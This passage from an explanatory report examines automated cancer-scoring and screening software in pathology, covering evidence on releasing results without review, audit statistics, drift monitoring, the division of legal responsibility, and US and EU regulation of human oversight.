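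Kitchener and colleagues advised against automation-assisted reading but called the no-further-review function very reliable. The 8% covers two systems and the 3.1% only one, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the trial is a counterexample to the assumption that a human reader is always safer than the automated system. The researchers still suggested that laboratories might keep a quick manual check for quality control.

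The National Health Service's cancer screening body approved the function in July 2011, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011), which relied on the supplier's announcement. Wales also planned to introduce it, and *A retrospective validation of the FocalPoint GS slide profiler NFR technology* (2019) tested it there by looking at disease that appeared between screening rounds. Public Health England's *Cervical screening* guidance on the function has been withdrawn because the screening programme no longer uses the equipment.

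The function disappeared because England changed its screening method, not because of a reported safety failure. *Reviewing historic SurePath slides* explains that by December 2019 every laboratory there tested first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and prepared slides with ThinPrep, a competitor of the SurePath method that FocalPoint slides used. Laboratories no longer examine HPV-negative samples under a microscope. Because the HPV test now rules out normal samples instead, the remaining slides are more likely to be abnormal, and clearing a fifth of them unread would probably miss more disease than it did in Manchester.

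Newer cytology software leaves the decision with people. Genius, from the American company Hologic, shows a gallery of suspicious cells to a reviewer, who decides on the diagnosis, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*. The FDA describes the system's purpose as assisting review. In Britain, the national screening committee was still gathering evidence on digital cytology in 2026, according to IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists.

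*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reports that cytologists confirmed over 99% of the results that software had called normal in a study of 0.7 million women, and suggests that software could exclude most normal cases. The figure is less impressive than it sounds because most slides are normal. In the Manchester trial, about 94.5% of slides were negative, so nearly 95% of slides picked at random would have been confirmed as normal. The share of all disease that falls among the unread slides, 3.1% in Manchester, is a more useful measure.

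### Ruling out normal biopsies

The equivalent evidence in histology is much more limited. In the 794 ordinary prostate biopsies that Olsson and colleagues tested, releasing the high-confidence benign results without review would have missed 1 of 354 cancers. That result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%.

The prostate program tested by Saraf and colleagues missed no cancers, but with only 109 in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%. The sample also favoured the software, because detectors are most likely to overlook small, low-grade cancers, and only 4 of the 109 were in the lowest grade group while 38 were in the highest. The researchers excluded slides with severe faults and used a single scanner model. Several of them work for the developer, Qritive, and they describe the program's outputs as prompts for review, not diagnoses.

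As with Galen Second Read, clearing a whole case is much harder than clearing one slide. A typical prostate case has 12 to 18 tissue cores, according to Saraf and colleagues. Olsson's system cleared 72% of benign biopsies, so if it cleared each core independently, it would clear all 12 cores from a healthy patient only 2% of the time. The real figure would be higher because cores from one patient tend to resemble each other. Most cases would still need a pathologist's review, but with fewer slides to read.

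A bowel biopsy without cancer may still show colitis or an infection, so a cancer detector can't establish that the biopsy is normal. That would require software that recognises every abnormality a pathologist is expected to report. For sentinel lymph nodes, Dutch guidelines require an immunostain whenever the routine slides look clear. Software that cleared those slides would save some reading time, but the immunostain would still be needed, and someone or another program would have to read the immunostained slides.

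No histology tool appears to have an authorisation like AutoPap's. Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read, ArteraAI Prostate and AIM-NASH all depend on a pathologist for each case. A Friends of Cancer Research white paper lists possible future uses, including a fully automated system that scans a slide and measures a biomarker, but it still specifies that a physician oversees and confirms the output. It also states that no regulator had cleared a device for any of these uses and that the FDA might not agree with the list.

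Confirmatory testing can still lead indirectly to results being released without review, because nobody checks the tumours that a model clears. Responsibility for such a result is as much a legal question as a technical one.

### Auditing the cases nobody reads

A laboratory that releases scores without a pathologist's review needs another way to find errors. The most direct is a random audit, in which pathologists read a sample of the released cases. The sample has to be random because errors can occur anywhere, even among the results to which the software assigned the highest confidence. Auditors should read these slides mixed in with their ordinary work and without seeing the software's result, because seeing it sways their judgment.

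An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad pn \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

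The rule of three puts the error rate below about 1% if auditors find no errors in 300 cases, and below about 0.1% if they find none in 3,000. If they find one error in the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60%, an audit that finds no errors in 3,000 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0.17%. If nobody can check a score on the slide, the laboratory learns almost nothing from rereading and has to audit with an orthogonal test. Auditing outcome-trained scores may require years of follow-up.

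A low error rate among released cases can also hide a higher rate of missed disease. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 slides, 500 of them with cancer, and releases 5,000 as benign. If 0.1% of the released slides are wrong, the laboratory has missed 5 cancers, or 1% of the 500.

Random audits are slow, and they are better at establishing a long-run error rate than at catching a sudden change. A laboratory that releases scores for 100 slides a day and audits 5 of them needs 600 working days, well over two years, to audit 3,000. If a new scanner raised the error rate to 1% in the meantime, the auditors would have to read 100 slides, on average, before they found the first error. That would take 20 working days, during which the laboratory would release scores for 2,000 slides, with about 20 errors.

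### Noticing drift

Sudden changes usually have a cause the laboratory knows about. Friends of Cancer Research lists many possible causes, including a new batch of antibody, different staining conditions and an update to the scanner's software. After any such change, the laboratory can stop releasing unread results and rerun a fixed set of reference slides. For a new scanner, it can scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the scores, as Olsson and colleagues did. For a new stain, it has to cut and stain new slices from stored blocks. The audit count also has to start again, because finding no errors in 3,000 cases from the old scanner is little evidence that scores from the new one are reliable.

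Detecting unannounced changes requires statistical monitoring. Olsson and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, to compare the predictions for new slides with those for the calibration set. It detected the change of scanner after 49 slides and the two outside laboratories after 10 and 12. A busy laboratory would process that many slides within a day. The test has a 5% false alarm rate, however, so a laboratory that ran it monthly would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without changes. A shift in the mix of patients could also trigger an alarm.

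The referral rate is even easier to track. If a laboratory scans 200 biopsies a day and normally refers 22%, it should refer between about 32 and 56 on 19 days out of 20. A run of days above that range suggests that the slides have changed. But a normal referral rate does not prove that the scores are reliable, because software can give wrong scores with high confidence on unfamiliar images.

Laboratories can also keep a discordance log, a record of every case in which later evidence, such as a repeat biopsy, the surgical specimen or a gene test, contradicts the released result. The Welsh study of disease between screening rounds applied the same idea to cervical smears. A log costs little and can reveal a pattern, such as several misses of the same rare tumour type. It can't give an error rate, because patients with a result of "benign" often have no further tests, and any missed cancer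 may take years to appear. The log should also include pathologists' corrections to the software's scores on referred cases. If these corrections become more frequent, the software may also be making more errors on the released cases, and a larger audit would show whether it is.

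## Who is responsible for the reported score

An audit can show that a released score was wrong, but not who should be held responsible for the harm. At least four parties help produce or use the score: the manufacturer, the laboratory, the pathologist who signs the report and the doctor who chooses the treatment. Regulators and professional bodies usually hold the pathologist responsible for the final interpretation. Whether that is fair depends on what the pathologist could have checked.

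### One wrong PD-L1 score

Suppose a patient's lung tumour contains 10,000 cancer cells, of which 4,000 stain for PD-L1, so the correct score is 40%. The tumour also contains 3,500 macrophages, immune cells that often carry PD-L1. The software counts them as stained cancer cells and reports a score of 56% (7,500 out of 13,500). The pathologist signs the report. The oncologist sees a score above 50% and prescribes immunotherapy alone, without the chemotherapy that would normally go with it at 40%, and the cancer grows.

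The manufacturer should have tested the software on tumours with many macrophages and warned users if it did badly on them. The laboratory should have tested the software on its own slides and taught its pathologists what to look for. The pathologist could have seen macrophages coloured as tumour in the overlay, so signing the report without noticing the error looks like a lapse. The oncologist could reasonably rely on the report, unless something else in the patient's record conflicted with it.

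More than one party can be liable for the same harm. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. A pathologist's negligence doesn't excuse a manufacturer that sold a defective product, and a court may divide the damages between them.

Responsibility changes if nobody can check the score against the slide, or if the laboratory released it without review. The table divides responsibility in a reasonable way, based on what each party could have known or done, but this division isn't settled law.

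| | Checkable score, reviewed | Uncheckable score, reviewed | Any score, released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Errors on tissue that it claimed the software could handle | The same, and most of the responsibility for the number itself | The same, if it sold the software for this use |
| Laboratory | Staining, scanning, local testing and training | The same, plus comparison with other tests or outcomes | The same, plus the decision to release and the audits |
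| Pathologist | Visible errors that a careful reader would catch | The sample, the tumour outline and the choice of patient | Nothing in the individual case, unless they approved the policy |
| Treating doctor | Conflicts with the rest of the patient's record | The same, and how much weight to give the score | The same, if the report states that nobody reviewed it |

Responsibility also depends on the cause of the error. If a TROP2 score is wrong because of background haze in the stain, the pathologist could have seen the haze and rejected the slide. But if the stain and tumour outline were good and the cut-off was badly chosen, reviewing the slide would not have helped.

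### How US rules build review into intended use

The FDA authorises software for a stated intended use, which for most pathology software includes a human reader. *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, a US federal regulation in the eCFR, defines the category that began with Paige Prostate. It covers software that gives information about areas of a slide image to help the user reach a diagnosis. The label must describe the software as an adjunct, state that users should combine it with a complete standard-of-care evaluation of the image, and describe situations in which the software may fail.

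Manufacturers in this category have to test the intended users with and without the software. This requirement is sensible when users can check the output, because the result depends on how they respond to it. A program that issued diagnoses without a human reader would not fit the category, and its manufacturer would need a different authorisation.

The FDA created a separate category for cancer prognosis in July 2025, when it authorised ArteraAI Prostate. The FDA's order requires clinical data independent of the development data and an analysis of relevant patient groups, but not a study of users with and without the software. The label must still call for a complete standard-of-care evaluation, but here that can only mean weighing the risk estimate against other information.

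The order names two risks to health: a wrong or missing result, and misinterpretation of the result by the user. It relies on testing and labelling to control both. A pathologist has to approve and release each report, but the order does not rely on the pathologist to notice a wrong risk estimate.

The test data show how much judgment this leaves to the treating doctor. According to the FDA's review, the study followed 886 patients at three US sites. Within ten years, the cancer spread to distant organs in 3.3% of patients the software rated low-risk and 28.1% of those it rated high-risk. Among the low-risk patients, the figure was 9.0% for African Americans and 2.9% for everyone else. Only 72 African American patients took part in the study, so the 9.0% is very uncertain, and the FDA advises users to take the small number into account.

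A doctor who treats an African American man with a low-risk result therefore has a warning but no reliable corrected figure. The pathologist can confirm that the slide contains cancer but can't say whether the man's risk is closer to 3% or 9%. If the doctor recommends less treatment and the cancer spreads, it would be odd to blame the pathologist who approved the report. Only the manufacturer could have recruited more patients to narrow the uncertainty, although it could point out that it disclosed the limitation.

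The FDA has since placed ArteraAI Breast in the same category. HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* (2026) dates the clearance to May.

### Higher demands on companion diagnostics

A companion diagnostic is a test that doctors need to use a particular drug safely and effectively. If the result is wrong, the patient may get the wrong drug, so the FDA has traditionally put these tests in class III, its highest risk class. Class III requires premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must show that the test itself is safe and effective. Class II tests usually need only clearance, in which the manufacturer must show that the test is equivalent to a product already on the market and meets any special requirements for that type of test.

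The FDA has begun to move some companion diagnostics into a lower regulatory class. Its *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026), published on 17 August, moves in situ hybridisation tests, including those for *HER2*, to class II. The order still requires manufacturers to measure how consistent results are between readers and on samples near the cut-off. The label must state, where appropriate, that a qualified or trained reader should interpret the result alongside other findings.

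The order has little immediate effect on automated scoring. The FDA states in the order that it had not authorised any test of this type that includes digital pathology software, with or without AI. The order also excludes immunostains, such as those for PD-L1 and TROP2. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) asked the agency in January 2026 to consider a lower class for immunostains as well, according to its article *FDA moves to reclassify diagnostic tests*.

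The College made that request while supporting a broader FDA proposal on DNA and RNA tests, *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems*. The FDA had not finalised the proposal by early September 2026, according to *FDA is Really Doing It* (2026), a Discoveries in Health Policy blog post written with ChatGPT.

A lower device class may also change who pays when a test is wrong. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer that followed the FDA's requirements from most claims under state law. Clearance usually gives no such protection. Manufacturers of new in situ hybridisation tests will therefore reach the market more easily but will probably be more exposed to patients' claims.

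### What the laboratory answers for

A device's intended use restricts the manufacturer much more than the laboratory. The FDA does not normally regulate how a laboratory uses a device, according to *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026), written for the Digital Pathology Association. Many laboratories run software that the FDA has not cleared, or use cleared software in ways that its label doesn't cover. People in the field usually call the result a laboratory-developed test.

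The FDA tried to regulate such tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down its rule in March 2025. The court held that the agency has authority over physical devices but not over the professional services laboratories provide with them. Silberman and colleagues caution that the law could still change. For now, a laboratory that skips the review described on a label doesn't automatically break FDA rules, but it takes on much of the burden of showing that its use of the software is safe.

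A laboratory's duty to show that its tests perform adequately comes mainly from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law that governs US clinical laboratories. A laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared test as directed must verify that the test performs as claimed, while one that modifies a test or develops its own must establish the performance itself. If a laboratory releases scores without review but the manufacturer tested the software only with a reviewer, the manufacturer's figures for assisted reading don't describe the laboratory's use of the software.

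CLIA regulations also require a qualified person to sign each tissue pathology report. An electronic signature must come from the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. The requirement is less clear for scores reported separately from the diagnosis. Silberman and colleagues note that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, treats an AI result as a laboratory test rather than a physician's service if producing it takes no physician's work. Blood chemistry results are already reported this way.

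Silberman and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a qualified pathologist oversee all clinical AI, even when its output needs no interpretation. A pathologist could oversee a system by approving the software, setting the release rules and reading the audit results, without reviewing every patient's slide.

Their recommendations make the laboratory responsible for much that a reviewer can't see on the screen. It must validate the software for each scanner model, set a minimum amount of usable tissue and run quality controls that stop invalid results from being reported. If a laboratory runs the TROP2 software on a scanner that the manufacturer didn't validate, the laboratory is largely at fault, even if a pathologist accepted the score.

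For a laboratory's local check, Silberman and colleagues accept comparing the software with a single pathologist. This is practical for a small department but a weak test. If the software and the pathologist both mistake macrophages for tumour, the software will pass, and the same pathologist will later sign the wrong scores.

Many US laboratories also seek voluntary accreditation from the College of American Pathologists. Albert reports that laboratories should validate AI tools even if the FDA has approved them, checking for bias and for changes in the patient population. The College's planned guide to AI will be advisory rather than legally binding.

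### European rules and human oversight

In the European Union, scoring software counts as a diagnostic device under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has four risk classes, from A to D. Companion diagnostics and software used to diagnose or stage cancer generally belong in class C, so a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess them before sale. The manufacturer must keep collecting performance data afterwards.

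A hospital can make software for its own use without involving a notified body, but only if it has a suitable quality system, does not pass the software to another organisation and reviews its experience of using it. The hospital then takes on most of the duties that a manufacturer would otherwise have.

The AI Act adds rules on human oversight for high-risk AI. A product counts as high-risk if it falls under one of the listed EU safety laws, which include the diagnostics regulation, and needs assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Most commercial cancer-scoring software meets both conditions. A tool a hospital builds for itself seems to fall outside this definition because no notified body assesses it, though its pathologists might rely on it just as heavily.

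Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
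- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it, and the radiology and pathology experiments described earlier give little reason to think that awareness prevents the bias. Article 14 also does not state that a person must check every output. It requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a manufacturer could argue that audits and a referral rule are enough for some results. A regulator might well disagree for a score that decides cancer treatment.

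Being able to override a score is also of limited use when the pathologist cannot check it. A pathologist can reverse a TROP2 result with one click but have no way to tell whether the reversal is right. Effective oversight would then depend on the sample checks, confirmatory tests and audits described earlier.

These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as diagnostic tests. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, so some older scoring tools may remain exempt for years.

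To comply, a laboratory will have to use the software as the manufacturer instructs and assign oversight to trained, competent people with real authority. It will also have to ensure that the input slides are suitable, monitor the software, suspend it and inform the manufacturer if it appears dangerous, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. For oversight, the laboratory could name the responsible pathologists, show them examples of the software's known errors, and give them time to reject a score and arrange an alternative. They need this time because a pathologist with 200 cases waiting would be unable to use the authority to override effectively.

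Separately, a patient may claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. This presumption should help most with scores that can't be checked, because a patient is even less able than a pathologist to show where the score went wrong.

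### The dispute over final responsibility

In a February 2026 statement to a US House subcommittee, the College of American Pathologists said, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses" (reported in CAP Today, 2026). US regulations are similar for the scanners that produce the images. eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* requires the labels of whole-slide imaging systems to state that a qualified pathologist is responsible for the safeguards that ensure a valid interpretation.

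There are good reasons to hold the pathologist responsible for the reported score. A pathologist knows the patient's history and may recognise a rare disease that the software was not trained to recognise. Patients and oncologists also benefit from having a named person who can answer questions about a report. And a person who expects to answer for an error has a reason to check the slide carefully, which they might not do if they could blame the software.

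Critics reply that this assigns blame for errors the person couldn't have found. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker.

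Bristow (2026), in *Industry Insights*, asked Audrey Bennett, a medical manager at Roche, who bears responsibility if an AI result determines whether a patient gets a targeted drug. Bennett answered that the pathologist has "final authority" to accept or reject the result. She also said that tools like Roche's TROP2 test can identify patterns that traditional visual scoring can't detect. Pathologists can still reject a poor sample, but it is hard to see on what grounds they could disagree with the ratio the test reports.

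Pathologists may be able to check a score without having full authority to change it. The FDA describes pathologists who use AIM-NASH in liver trials as "fully responsible for final interpretation". Under the workflow that European regulators accepted, however, those pathologists must keep a score that differs from their own by only one point. If the FDA expects the same workflow, they are fully responsible for some scores that they disagree with but cannot change.

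Bennett compares software to a microscope, which pathologists use without understanding all of its technology. The comparison is reasonable but limited, like the earlier one with molecular tests. When a sequencing machine misreads a gene, most people would first hold the laboratory that ran it or the company that made it responsible. The comparison therefore supports holding pathologists responsible for using the software properly, but not for every number it produces.

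Holding pathologists responsible for scores they cannot check could also make care worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 such scores are wrong, and a worried pathologist rejects 100 without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, the pathologist will reject 2 wrong scores and 98 right ones, and will still report the other 18 wrong scores. The 98 patients whose correct scores were rejected may face a delay, another biopsy or a cruder test.

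### What mock jurors decide

Two experiments on mock jurors suggest that software's advice affects how people judge a doctor, though neither involved pathologists. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who didn't. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage.

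Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, about 50% sided with the patient, which was not clearly different from the result without AI.

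If real juries react in the same way, a pathologist who reports a wrong score after overriding the software will be in a worse position than one who reports the same wrong score by accepting the software's result. That would give pathologists a reason to accept scores, in addition to the psychological pull of a displayed number. It would also give them a reason to keep quiet about disagreements, which would defeat the purpose of a review record. But these participants read short vignettes, while a real jury would hear expert witnesses explain what a reasonable pathologist could have seen. Many claims also settle before trial.

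### What the record and the report should state

Nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what each party did. If the laboratory's system stores only the final PD-L1 score, an investigator can't tell whether the software produced it, the pathologist changed it or anyone looked at the slide. For each automated score, the laboratory's record should contain:

- Software and version: The product name alone may not be enough. According to Medical Device Developments' *ArteraAI Prostate software secures FDA de novo authorisation*, Artera also offers its prostate test through its own laboratory in Florida. Silberman and colleagues describe a test that combines images with clinical data, while the FDA-authorised software calculates its risks from images alone.
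- Input: This means the slide, stain, scanner and settings, the region analysed and anything that the software excluded. The FDA has approved a plan that lets Artera add scanners without a new application each time, so the same product may run on different machines.
- Score before review: The system should save the software's original output so that nobody can overwrite it.
- Score after review: The record should include the pathologist's own estimate, if they made one, and whether they made it before or after seeing the software's score.
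- Reason for any change: "Disagree" is too vague. "Macrophages counted as tumour cells" or "blurred area excluded" lets someone else check the decision.
- Extent of review: The record should name the reviewer and state what they checked, such as the sample, the overlay or the score itself. If nobody reviewed the case, it should state that and identify the rule that allowed the release.

The report to the treating doctor can be much shorter. It should name the software and version, give the final score and state whether a pathologist reviewed it. For a score that a pathologist can't check, the report should also say that the pathologist checked only the sample. Wording such as "software score, tissue quality confirmed by pathologist" would keep an oncologist from taking the signature as confirmation of the calculation.

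If the pathologist in the PD-L1 case had excluded the macrophages and recalculated, the record would show a score of 56% before review, a score of 40% after it, and the reason for the change. If the pathologist had opened the overlay and still accepted 56%, the record would suggest that they missed a visible error. If they had never opened the overlay, an investigator would ask whether the laboratory had given them enough time. And if ten earlier cases had been corrected for the same reason, the laboratory should have warned its staff and told the manufacturer.

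The laboratory also has to keep these records long enough. The AI Act requires keeping logs for at least six months, but an estimate of ten-year relapse risk may take ten years to prove wrong. US laboratories have to keep pathology reports and tissue slides for at least ten years, and they could keep the scoring record for the same period. They should also keep it for every case, including those in which the pathologist and the software agreed. A pathologist accused of wrongly overriding the software could then show how often their earlier overrides had turned out to be right.
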